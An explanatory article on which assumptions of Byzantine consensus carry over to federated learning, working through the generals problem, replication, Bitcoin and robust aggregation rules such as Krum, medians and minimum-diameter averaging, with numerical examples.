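# Byzantine Consensus and Federated Learning: Which Assumptions Carry Over

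## What Byzantine consensus assumes and what federated learning does

Byzantine consensus methods let a group of computers agree on a result even if some of them crash, make errors, send false messages or collude. The methods grew out of a NASA-sponsored project on fault-tolerant computers in the late 1970s, and blockchains use the same idea. Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the phones or hospitals that hold it. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends an update to a central machine, which averages the updates.

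Participants in federated learning, like those in a consensus system, can break down or cheat. Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, survey work that applies ideas from consensus to model training, with tools ranging from filters for suspicious corrections to blockchains. Whether those ideas work there depends on what the consensus proofs assume. Some of these assumptions are easy to miss because they are true inside a consensus system.

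A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol by a participant, including lying, colluding and sending different messages to different receivers. It can be accidental or malicious. Bouhata and colleagues, for example, include a temporary malfunction that corrupts a machine's internal state. Below, n is the number of participants and f is the largest number that may be faulty.

### The Byzantine generals problem

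In 1980 *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that three processors cannot tolerate a fault in one of them. Engineers had generally assumed they could, since the two good processors would outvote the faulty one. But a faulty processor can equivocate, sending conflicting messages to different receivers, and with only three processors the two good ones cannot work out what happened. In 1982 *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, retold the result as a story about an army, and the story gave the field its name.

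Several generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. Some of the generals may be traitors, possibly including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Three generals cannot be sure of meeting both conditions if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat". The second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages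 as before, so he attacks again. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged requires Lieutenant 2 to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants now do different things, which breaks the first condition. More elaborate protocols fail too, because a traitor can lie consistently and keep the two situations indistinguishable.

A fourth general makes agreement possible when there is one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he heard to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three values he holds, with "retreat" as the default if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant holds two copies of the true order and at most one false report, so he follows the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay honestly. Even if they received three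 different orders, they all hold the same three values after the exchange and reach the same decision.

The general bound follows from the case of three. Suppose a protocol let 3f generals withstand f traitors. Three generals could then divide the 3f roles equally among themselves and run it. One traitor among the three would control only f roles, which the protocol tolerates, so the three generals would have solved the three-general problem, which has no solution. So n must be at least 3f+1. Lamport and colleagues also give a protocol that works at exactly that number by repeating the relay step recursively, but it requires a very large number of messages.

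Approximate agreement needs the same 3f+1 generals as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues show this by having the commander name a time of attack and requiring only that loyal lieutenants attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the commander's time if he is loyal. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could also agree exactly, which is impossible. The commander would send 1:00 for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who ended up at 1:10 or earlier would attack, one at 1:50 or later would retreat, and one in between would ask the other lieutenant and copy his decision, or retreat if the other was undecided too.

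A signature that nobody can forge does help. In the three-general example, Lieutenant 1 could then demand to see the signed order that Lieutenant 2 claims to have received. If the commander had signed both "attack" and "retreat", both lieutenants would know he was a traitor and could fall back on an agreed rule. Lamport and colleagues show that the generals can cope with any number of traitors if they use signed messages.

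That result still depends on timing, because a lieutenant has to know when no further message will come. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for networks like the internet, where a slow computer can't be distinguished from a failed one. The protocol uses signatures but still needs 3f+1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones. With n participants, it has to proceed after n−f have answered, since the other f may never answer. But those f may be correct and slow, in which case f of the answers received may be faulty. Correct answers are then sure to outnumber faulty ones only if n−2f is greater than f, which means n must be at least 3f+1.

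Computer scientists usually require three properties of a consensus protocol. Agreement means that no two correct participants settle on different results. Validity ties the agreed result to what honest participants put in; in the generals story, it requires loyal lieutenants to follow a loyal commander's order. Termination means that every correct participant eventually reaches a result. Without validity, the generals could meet the other two requirements by always retreating. Validity is also the property whose definition is least settled. Lamport and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not make the army adopt a bad plan, but they noted that this is hard to formalize because it requires defining a bad plan, and they did not try. They did not need a definition for a yes-or-no order, because neither outcome is bad if the loyal generals are nearly evenly split. That reasoning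 does not extend to a model with millions of parameters, and later work had to define validity separately for vectors.

### Replicas that run the same program

State machine replication uses agreement on a single order of inputs to run copies of one program on several computers. Schneider set out the method in 1990 in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*. The operator installs the same program on several machines, called replicas, and starts them all in the same state. A consensus protocol delivers the same requests to every correct replica in the same order. The program is deterministic, meaning that its output depends only on the requests it has processed so far, not on the clock or the machine's speed. Every correct replica therefore passes through the same states and gives identical outputs.

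A user of the service can find the right answer without knowing which replicas to trust by waiting for f+1 identical replies from different replicas. At most f replicas are faulty, so at least one of those replies comes from a correct replica, and every other correct replica would have given the same one.

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, one replica, the primary, gives each request a number and forwards it to the others. The replicas exchange two more rounds of messages, which ensure that no two correct replicas execute different requests under the same number, even if the primary is faulty. The replicas then execute the request and reply directly to the user. A file service that Castro and Liskov built this way ran 3% slower than the standard unreplicated version.

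Byzantine consensus protocols protect the processing of inputs but do little for their quality. Lamport and colleagues state that majority voting relies on all nonfaulty processors producing the same output, and that a faulty sensor may feed every processor the same meaningless value. Castro and Liskov similarly note that their protocol doesn't stop an authorized user from writing garbage into a shared file. Their remedy is access control, which lets the operator shut out a known offender, but somebody has to recognize the garbage first.

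Schneider discusses one case in which honest participants disagree, the closest this older literature comes to federated learning. Suppose several copies of a program each read a sensor and send the reading to the replicated service. Because they read at slightly different moments, even correct copies send different numbers. Schneider suggests collecting 2f+1 readings and using the median. If at most f readings are faulty, there is always a correct reading at or above the median and another at or below it, so the median lies within the range of correct readings. This works well for sensors because they all measure one quantity and their correct readings fall in a narrow range, but it gives little guidance for participants who measure different things.

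### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers and stored in blocks that each refer to the one before. In 2008, Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* proposed one as a form of electronic cash. It had to prevent double spending, in which the owner of a coin signs it over to two people. Each signature looks valid on its own, so the recipients need to know which transfer came first. The computers in the network, called nodes, must therefore agree on one order of transactions.

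Nakamoto's network has no fixed membership. If its nodes counted one vote per participant, anyone able to obtain many internet addresses would win the vote, so they count computing work instead. To add a block, a node has to find a number that gives the block a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) with a required run of zeros. Finding the number takes many attempts, but other nodes can check it in one. Nodes treat the longest chain, the one with the most work behind it, as the true record. If two nodes find a block at about the same time, the network may briefly hold two versions until one branch grows longer.

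This kind of agreement is probabilistic and assumes that honest nodes hold most of the computing power. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with 10% of the power has less than a 0.1% chance of reversing a payment once five more blocks have followed it. If the attacker has 45%, the recipient has to wait for 340 blocks to get the same assurance.

The validity check, which involves no counting, matters more for the comparison with federated learning. A node accepts a block only if every transaction in it is valid, meaning that the owner signed it and has not already spent the coin. Any node can apply this rule to the public record without consulting other nodes. The check limits even an attacker who outpaces everyone else. As Nakamoto notes, such an attacker can take back his own recent payments but cannot create money or spend other people's coins, because honest nodes would reject the block.

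### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google with mobile phones in mind. The participants that hold data are the clients, and the server is the machine that combines their work. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks a random share of the clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers (parameters) that determine its predictions.
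2. Each selected client trains the model on its own data. It repeatedly computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the error fastest, and steps the opposite way.
3. Each client sends the result to the server. What it sends is its update, here the change in the parameters.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

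Write wₜ for the model at the start of round t, uₖ for the update from client k, dₖ for the number of training examples that client k holds, and D for the total over the clients taking part. The new model is then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (dₖ / D) · uₖ

If every client takes one gradient step on all of its data, this weighted sum equals the step that a single machine would have taken on all the participating clients' data. In practice, clients take many steps before they report, because communication is the bottleneck. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, the extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

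Clients have to begin each round from the same model, much as replicas have to begin in the same state. Replicas need a shared start so that their outputs are identical. Clients' outputs should differ, since averaging identical models would gain nothing, but the clients need a shared start for the average to be useful. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognize handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average of the two was a bad model when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either model alone.

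These differences between honest clients, usually called heterogeneity, arise because each client's data reflect one user or institution. According to McMahan and colleagues, a defining property of federated learning is that no client's data represent the whole population. They state formally that a model's error on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to its error on all clients' data. Some users also produce far more data than others.

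In federated learning, the data stay on users' devices to protect privacy. A phone keyboard, for example, learns from everything its owner types, including passwords and messages. Even an update can leak information. For a simple model that counts words, the nonzero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user entered. This is a good reason for the server not to look closely at individual updates, let alone the data behind them. Castro and Liskov point out that replicas, by contrast, need the data in the clear to execute requests efficiently, and that a faulty replica may leak them.

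McMahan and colleagues mention clients that send corrupted updates, and leave the problem outside the scope of their work.

### Four replicas and four hospitals

In a simple example with f = 1, four replicas of a program keep a running total. They receive the numbers 12, 7 and 30 in that order. Three replicas report 49 and the fourth reports 51. Two matching replies are enough to accept a result, so the total is 49 and the fourth replica is faulty. Anyone who knows the inputs can confirm this by adding them up.

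Suppose four hospitals are training a model to predict complications after surgery. They hold 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 patient records. One parameter, currently 0.50, expresses how strongly a patient's age raises the predicted risk. The first three hospitals send updates of +0.10, +0.12 and +0.08 for this parameter, and the fourth sends −0.40.

The fourth hospital may have sent −0.40 because a clerk swapped the labels for "complication" and "no complication", or because an intruder chose the number. Or it may be a children's hospital, where the youngest patients run the greatest risk, and −0.40 is what its records correctly imply. The server receives the same number in every case. It is in the same position as Lieutenant 1, but another participant would not necessarily help. A fourth general helps Lieutenant 1 because he can report on the same order, whereas a fifth hospital reports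 on its own patients, which helps the server judge the odd update only if those patients resemble the fourth hospital's.

Unlike an odd reply from a replica, an odd update from a hospital doesn't prove a fault, but the server must still decide whether to include it. If the server includes all four updates, the weighted average is −0.102 and the parameter falls to about 0.40. If it drops the fourth, the parameter rises to about 0.60. If the fourth hospital is honest, dropping its update discards 40% of the patients and produces a model that is wrong about children. If that hospital is faulty, including its update lowers a parameter that the other three updates would all raise.

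More information, such as earlier updates from the same hospital or a small set of trusted records at the server, might break the tie. But each requires an assumption that consensus does not, so the resulting protection should not be credited to consensus.

### Six assumptions

The guarantees of replication and blockchains depend on six assumptions, though not every protocol uses all of them. In federated learning, these assumptions can fail separately.

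1. Correct participants produce the same output. Without this, f+1 matching replies settle nothing, and a participant who differs from the rest has not thereby shown himself to be faulty.

2. Anyone can check a proposal. A Bitcoin node tests each transaction against public rules and a public record. The natural test of an update would be to repeat the training, which requires the client's private data, and a repetition would still not reveal whether the labels were right.

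3. The number of faulty participants is bounded. The bound may be a third of the replicas or half of the computing power, but the proofs always need one. Schneider notes that designers typically choose f from statistics on how often components fail. It is much less clear where such a number would come from when the clients are strangers, or when one person can register a thousand of them.

4. A participant is either correct or arbitrarily faulty. The proofs trust correct participants completely and expect anything at all from the others. A hospital that follows the training protocol to the letter on wrongly labelled records fits neither description well.

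5. Participants need exact agreement. Two copies of a ledger that differ by one payment are a failure. Two copies of a model that differ slightly in every parameter may make the same predictions, and where a single trusted server computes the average, the clients have nothing to agree on among themselves.

6. Messages are authentic and eventually arrive. A receiver knows who sent a message, and delays do not grow forever. The phones that McMahan and colleagues describe take part only while they are charging on unmetered wi-fi, and which phones those are may depend on the data they hold: speakers of American and British English plug in at different times of day.

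## Proofs for clients that share one data distribution

Replication, which Castro and Liskov used to protect a file service from faulty machines, does not work for distributed training. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. If the machines agree on a sample of data and each computes the update from it, they all repeat the same heavy computation, so spreading the work over many machines gains nothing. If they instead agree on an update that one machine has proposed, the others cannot tell whether the proposer, which may be faulty, computed it from real data.

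Agreeing on a sample is wasteful even where machines can share data, and federated learning rules it out because clients would have to reveal their data to one another. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, raise the privacy objection and add that replicas need several rounds of communication to agree on each training step. With models as large as today's, this communication can cancel the benefit of distributing the work.

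Blanchard and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that the machines agree. A single trusted server collects one update from each client and combines them with an aggregation rule that limits how far f faulty clients can shift the result. Each honest client's update is a gradient computed on a sample of data, and the server uses the combined gradient to update the model. The proofs allow faulty clients to send anything, collude, know the aggregation rule and see the honest updates before choosing their own.

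### One faulty client controls an average

Ordinary averaging fails this test with a single faulty client. Suppose the server computes λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where Vᵢ is the update from client i and none of the weights λᵢ is zero. To make the result equal some vector U, client n sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Putting this into the sum cancels every honest update and leaves U.

In an example with five equally weighted clients and a one-parameter model, the four honest gradients are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which add up to 4. The faulty client can bring the average to −1 by sending −9, which makes the total −5. The server then moves the parameter in the wrong direction, although the honest clients agree almost exactly on the right one.

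Unequal weights do not help, since a faulty client with a small weight can send a larger vector. The server could set the faulty client's weight to zero only if it knew which client was faulty. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that averaging a random subset of the updates also fails if the faulty clients know the server's random choices. Rejecting very large vectors is not enough either. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that faulty updates of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage.

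### Krum

Instead of averaging, the server could pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This rule withstands one faulty client but not two. Suppose a sixth client, also faulty, joins the example and sends −1. The first faulty client has pulled the average away from the honest updates, and −1 is now the average of all six. The average of a set of points always has the smallest sum of squared distances to them, so the server picks −1, whose sum is about 80, over the best honest update, whose sum is about 102.

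Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, avoids this by ignoring distant updates:

1. Compute the squared distance between every two updates.
2. Give each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to the n−f−2 updates nearest to it.
3. Output the update with the lowest score. If several tie, take the one from the client with the lowest number.

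With the original five clients and f = 1, each score counts the 5−1−2 = 2 nearest neighbours:

| Client | Update | Squared distances to its two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 (faulty) | −9 | 98.01 and 100 | 198.01 |

Clients 1 and 4 tie, so Krum outputs client 1's update, 1.0.

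Krum does not always pick an honest client. If the honest gradients had been 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, a faulty client could have sent 1.15 and won with a score of 0.005, ahead of 0.0125 for its closest rivals. But 1.15 is a harmless value here, as it lies between two honest updates. What Blanchard and colleagues set out to guarantee is that the output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, whoever sent it. This is a validity condition for vectors, since it ties the result to what honest clients would have computed. (They also require that the output does not vary too wildly.)

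Choosing one update discards the work of all the other clients and loses the noise reduction that averaging brings. Blanchard and colleagues propose a variant, m-Krum, that selects an update, removes it from the list, repeats this until it has m updates, and averages them.

### Medians and trimmed means

Three other rules borrow from statistics, where outliers are an old problem.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values separately for each parameter.
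- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining n−2f.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. The distances are not squared. With squared distances, the same definition would give the ordinary average.

In the example, the coordinate-wise median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops −9 and 1.1 and averages the rest to about 0.97, so it discards an honest value along with the faulty one. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, again 1.0. In a larger model, each of these rules may output a vector that no client sent.

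Chen and colleagues use a bound on how far faulty clients can move the geometric median. Let a be the share of updates that may lie anywhere, with a below one half, and suppose the rest lie within a distance r of some point. The geometric median then lies within

2(1−a) / (1−2a) · r

of that point. If 80% of the updates are within r, the bound is about 2.7r. At 60% it is 6r, and at 51% it is 51r. So the guarantee holds for any majority, but it is weak for a narrow one.

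To reduce noise, Chen and colleagues divide the clients into groups, average the updates within each group, and take the geometric median of the group averages. With 100 clients, 20 of them faulty, the server could form 50 groups of two. The faulty clients can spoil at most 20 groups, which leaves at least 30 clean ones. Fewer, larger groups would give more accurate averages, but there must be more than 2f groups. In their analysis, the error is at most about √f times the best achievable error without faults.

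### Close to a common mean

In the proof for Krum, closeness to honest updates takes the place of identical replies. Suppose Krum picks a faulty client's update. Its score is based on its distances to n−f−2 neighbours, of which at most f are faulty, so at least n−2f−2 are honest. Blanchard and colleagues require 2f+2 to be less than n, so at least one neighbour is honest. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, so if honest clients' scores are low, the faulty update must lie near at least one honest update.

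Faulty clients can raise an honest client's score only up to a limit set by the distances between honest updates. The score leaves out the f+1 updates farthest from the client's own. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as every update the score counts. Each distance in the score, even one to a faulty update, is therefore no greater than some distance between two honest updates. The rest of the proof depends on how far apart the honest updates are.

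This is where the proof uses the assumption that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution. Write g for the true gradient and σ² for the expected squared distance between an honest update and g. For two honest clients i and j,

E‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² = E‖Vᵢ − g‖² + E‖Vⱼ − g‖² = 2σ²

where E stands for the expected value and ‖·‖ for length. The first equality holds because both updates have the mean g and their errors are independent. If the clients' updates had different means, the squared distance between those means would come on top of the noise. Each client can reduce the noise by computing its gradient on more examples, but that would not bring the means together.

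In replication, f+1 identical replies identify the correct output. Here the honest updates may all differ, but they scatter around the same vector, so a tight majority shows roughly where that vector is. The clients are like the sensors in Schneider's example, which all measure one quantity. An operator who owns the data can give clients the same distribution by dealing out examples at random from a common pool, but nobody can do this in federated learning. Chen and colleagues had Google's phone keyboard in mind, but they too assume that all examples come from one distribution and leave unevenly distributed data to future work. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, observe that clients rarely share a distribution in practice.

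Blanchard and colleagues list "biases in the way the data samples are distributed" among the possible causes of Byzantine failures. By that standard, a children's hospital among general hospitals is faulty, and a rule that discards its update works as intended. Treating skewed data as a fault may be reasonable in a data centre, where the skew is an accident, but it defeats the purpose of federated learning if the skewed sample is a real population that the model is supposed to serve.

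### How much noise the proofs allow

A shared distribution is not sufficient for Krum. The noise must also be small compared with the gradient, or faulty clients can hide in it. Blanchard and colleagues require η·σ < ‖g‖, where

η² = 2 · ( n − f + [f(n−f−2) + f²(n−f−1)] / (n−2f−2) )

For five clients and f = 1, η is √18, or about 4.2, so the true gradient must be more than 4.2 times as long as the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. The first example easily meets this condition, since the honest updates differ from 1.0 by at most 0.1.

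The requirement becomes much harder to meet with more clients. Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020), in *Garfield*, a software library for training with faulty machines, list such conditions for several rules. One of them, MDA, examines every group of n−f updates, finds the group whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. For 100 clients and f = 20, their formulas give:

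| Rule | Fewest updates needed for f = 20 | Required ratio of gradient to noise (n = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 43 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 41 | 8.9 |
| MDA | 41 | 0.7 |

MDA tolerates far more noise than Krum, but it has to examine about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 80 clients. Blanchard and colleagues had considered a rule of this kind and rejected it because it required too much computation.

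A ratio of 36 is hard to reach. The noise falls with the square root of the number of examples behind each gradient, so a client whose noise is as large as the gradient would need about 1,300 times as many examples, but Chen and colleagues name small local datasets as one of the basic difficulties of federated learning. The condition also eventually fails as training approaches a good model, because the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise generally remains. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem to mean that training reaches a region where the gradient is small. Inside that region, faulty clients can use the noise to steer the result, and researchers have since built attacks that exploit this weakness. To check whether a given training run meets the condition, Guerraoui and colleagues supply a tool that estimates the true gradient from a very large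 sample and reports how often the condition holds.

Even where the proofs apply, faulty clients do some harm. This is a real difference from replication, where f faulty replicas have no effect on the answer as long as f stays within the bound. Yin and colleagues prove that, for error functions shaped like a bowl (strongly convex), no rule can guarantee an error in the learned parameters below the order of

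(1/√b) · (f/n + 1/√n)

where b is the number of examples each client holds. Ignoring constant factors, suppose each client has 100 examples. Without faults, going from 100 clients to 10,000 cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.001. With 10% of the clients faulty, it only goes from 0.02 to 0.011, and no number of additional clients will bring it below 0.01. More examples per client would help, but federated learning on phones has the opposite profile, with many clients and little data on each.

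The trimmed mean achieves this best possible rate in Yin and colleagues' analysis, and so does the coordinate-wise median if each client has enough examples. Both results omit the number of parameters from the rate and assume fairly well-behaved noise. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under weaker assumptions about the noise, the error of both rules exceeds the optimum by a factor of the square root of the number of parameters, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

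### Why an honest majority is enough

The coordinate-wise median works with 2f+1 clients and Krum with 2f+3, whereas the generals needed 3f+1. The difference comes from the trusted server. A traitorous general can tell two lieutenants different things, but a faulty client reports only to the server, so it gains nothing by equivocating. The server then sends the same new model to everyone, so the honest clients start the next round in agreement without exchanging messages. Liu and colleagues note that clients can run the same algorithms without a server by using a Byzantine broadcast protocol, provided that f is less than n/3, which is the same bound the generals needed.

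The lower requirement also depends on deadlines. In these proofs, the server knows when each update is due. Blanchard and colleagues count a missing update as zero, and Liu and colleagues remove the client from the system, since only a faulty client can miss the deadline. If honest clients can be slow, the server cannot safely wait for the last f updates, so a rule that needs q updates requires q+f clients, as Guerraoui and colleagues point out. The median needs 2f+1 updates and therefore 3f+1 clients, the same number as in Castro and Liskov's protocol and for much the same reason. A server that trains on phones can still impose a deadline, but then it has to treat an honest phone that loses its connection as faulty.

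Liu and colleagues prove that without an honest majority, when f is at least n/2, no deterministic algorithm can keep the error within any fixed limit. Suppose two clients send 1, two send 1,000, and f is 2. Either pair may be the honest one, and a single output cannot be close to both values. Signatures allow the generals to cope with any number of traitors, but they don't help here, because the server can already identify who sent each value and still can't tell which clients are honest.

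Krum, the trimmed mean and Chen and colleagues' grouping also need a value for f in advance, to decide how many neighbours to count, how many values to drop or how many groups to form. Like Schneider, Chen and colleagues suggest basing f on statistics about past failures, which are a poor guide to future attacks.

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable, and note that an operator could replicate it by the classical method. Replication suits the server better than the clients because the aggregation rule is deterministic, so correct copies of the server that receive the same updates compute the same model.

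## Proofs about agreement between clients without a trusted server

If the hospitals do not trust any single organisation to run the server, they can send their updates directly to one another. This brings back the Byzantine generals problem, because a faulty client can equivocate, and honest clients that receive different messages will compute different results from the same aggregation rule. The clients therefore need to agree, but it is not obvious what they should agree on, because honest clients, unlike correct replicas, produce different vectors, and none of these is the right answer.

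The older validity conditions are little help in federated learning. Strong validity, for example, requires that if all honest participants start with the same value, they settle on it. Honest clients almost never start with the same vector, so this condition would let them settle on any vector.

### The range of the honest inputs

Approximate agreement is a weaker form of consensus, dating from the 1980s, for participants whose inputs differ. It requires honest participants to end up with values that are close to each other and within the range of the honest inputs, as El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) describe in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*. Suppose the fourth hospital, which sent −0.40, is faulty. The other three sent +0.10, +0.12 and +0.08, so each must end up with a value between +0.08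 and +0.12.

For vectors, the usual counterpart of the range is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the honest inputs (with nonnegative weights that add up to 1). Three honest vectors with two parameters each span a triangle, for instance. Convex validity requires the output to lie in this hull. This is attractive because it preserves what the honest clients have in common. For example, if every honest update raises the sum of two parameters, the output does too.

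Nobody knows which f clients are faulty. Any group of n−f clients may be the honest one, so the output has to lie in the convex hull of every such group's vectors. Suppose f is 1 and three clients train a model with two parameters, and their vectors form a triangle. The hull of each pair is one side of the triangle, and no point lies on all three sides.

The same construction works in d dimensions, with f clients at each of the d+1 corners of a simplex. Leaving out the clients at one corner leaves the opposite face, and the faces have no point in common, so (d+1)f clients are not enough. With one more client, any d+1 groups leave out at most (d+1)f clients between them, so at least one client belongs to all of them, and its vector lies in all their hulls. Helly's theorem then guarantees a point common to the hulls of all groups, so (d+1)f+1 clients are enough.

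Convex validity therefore requires n to be greater than (d+1)f. A model with a million parameters needs more than a million clients to tolerate one faulty client. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that when clients exchange vectors over a network with unlimited delays, the known solution needs more than (d+2)f clients, and each client must do on the order of nᵈ computations per round.

### Boxes and balls

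The easiest way to avoid this problem is to treat each parameter separately. Box validity requires each parameter of the output to lie within the range of the honest clients' values for that parameter. The output therefore lies in the smallest axis-aligned box containing the honest clients' vectors. If a trusted server collects the updates, the coordinate-wise median meets this condition whenever a majority of clients is honest.

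But the corners of a box can be far from anything the honest clients sent. Suppose three honest clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each of which raises the sum of the parameters by 1. Their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which lies in the box but leaves the sum unchanged.

In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, a preprint from May 2026, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues instead propose enclosing-ball validity, which requires the output to lie in the smallest ball that contains all honest vectors. This ball contains the convex hull of the honest vectors, so the condition is weaker than convex validity. A point in the box, by contrast, may be up to √d·r from the ball's centre, where r is the ball's radius. For a model with a million parameters, that is 1,000 times the radius.

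They prefer a ball because useful aggregation rules often leave the hull slightly. Suppose about a third of the clients send (0, 0), a third (1, 0) and a third (0, 1). The geometric median is close to (0.21, 0.21). If the clients that send (0, 1) are faulty, the honest hull is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the geometric median violates convex validity although it is not far from the segment.

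Exact enclosing-ball validity can still require nearly as many clients as convex validity. Cambus and colleagues prove that no algorithm achieves it with (d+1)f−d clients or fewer, but their proof requires f to be at least d−1, so it does not cover a large model with only a few faulty clients.

They then relax the condition and let the output lie anywhere within c·r of the ball's centre, for some constant c. This version needs only an honest majority. The server, which they assume is trusted, can draw the smallest ball around each group of n−f clients. If n is greater than 2f, any two groups share at least one client, so any two balls overlap. Three balls may still have no common point, just as three coins pushed together on a table leave a gap in the middle. Making each coin about 15% wider closes the gap. In higher dimensions, the balls never have to grow by more than a factor of √2 (about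 1.41), however many parameters there are. Without an honest majority, no constant would be enough, because two groups may have no client in common.

The rule that achieves this factor has to examine every group of n−f clients. For other rules, Cambus and colleagues prove the following factors. (The medoid is the update with the smallest sum of distances to all the others, and MDA is the minimum-diameter averaging described above.)

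| Rule | Proven factor c | n = 10, f = 1 | n = 10, f = 3 | n = 10, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 1 + 2f/(n−f) | 1.22 | 1.86 | 2.33 |
| Geometric median | 2(n−f)/(n−2f) | 2.25 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Medoid | (3n−2f)/(n−2f) | 3.5 | 6 | 11 |

Honest vectors lie within r of the centre, so any two are at most 2r apart. MDA picks the group with the smallest diameter, so that group's diameter is also at most 2r. With ten clients and f = 3, the group has seven members, of which at least four are honest. Each faulty member lies within 2r of an honest one, and so within 3r of the centre. The average of the seven is then at most (4·r + 3·3r)/7, or 1.86r, from the centre. The factor for the geometric median is the same bound that Chen and colleagues used, with a = f/n.

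These factors are upper bounds that may not be tight, so the table doesn't rank the rules by how well they work. More importantly, a bounded distance doesn't guarantee an accurate model. Even the exact condition allows any value in the smallest interval containing the honest clients' updates, so it rules out less when those updates differ more. If all four hospitals are honest, that interval runs from −0.40 to +0.12, and a server could lower the parameter by 0.40 or raise it by 0.12 and still satisfy the condition.

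### Distance from the honest average

A server that could recognise the faulty clients would usually average the rest. In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) therefore study how close an aggregation rule can get to that average without knowing which clients are faulty. They give every client the same weight because a faulty client could lie about how much data it has.

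Their measure of error adjusts for the difficulty of each case. The server computes the average of every group of n−f vectors and finds the smallest ball containing these candidate averages. If exactly f clients are faulty, one of the candidates is the average of the honest clients' vectors. A rule has an approximation factor of α if the distance between its output and this honest average is never more than α times the ball's radius.

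For the four hospitals with f = 1, leaving out one hospital at a time gives candidate averages of 0.10, −0.06, −0.07 and −0.07. The smallest interval containing them has a centre of about 0.01 and a radius of about 0.09. Choosing the centre gives a factor of 1, which is the best possible. If the fourth hospital is faulty and sends −1,000 instead, the centre moves to about −167, but the factor is still 1 because the radius also grows.

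A good factor is therefore of little use without a validity condition, and the validity conditions reduce accuracy. MDA satisfies strong validity and has a factor of 2, since its output is always one of the candidate averages. In the example, it outputs 0.10 whether the fourth hospital sends −0.40 or −1,000. The best known factor under box validity is 2√min(n, d), which is 20 for 100 clients and a large model. Under convex validity, it is about 2d, and no rule can have a factor below 2d.

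Convex validity does so badly because it can force the output away from what most honest clients sent. Suppose four clients train a model with two parameters and f is 1. Two honest clients send (10.1, 10) and (10, 10.1), and the third honest client and the faulty client both send (0, 0). The only point in the convex hull of every group of three is (0, 0), but the honest average is (6.7, 6.7).

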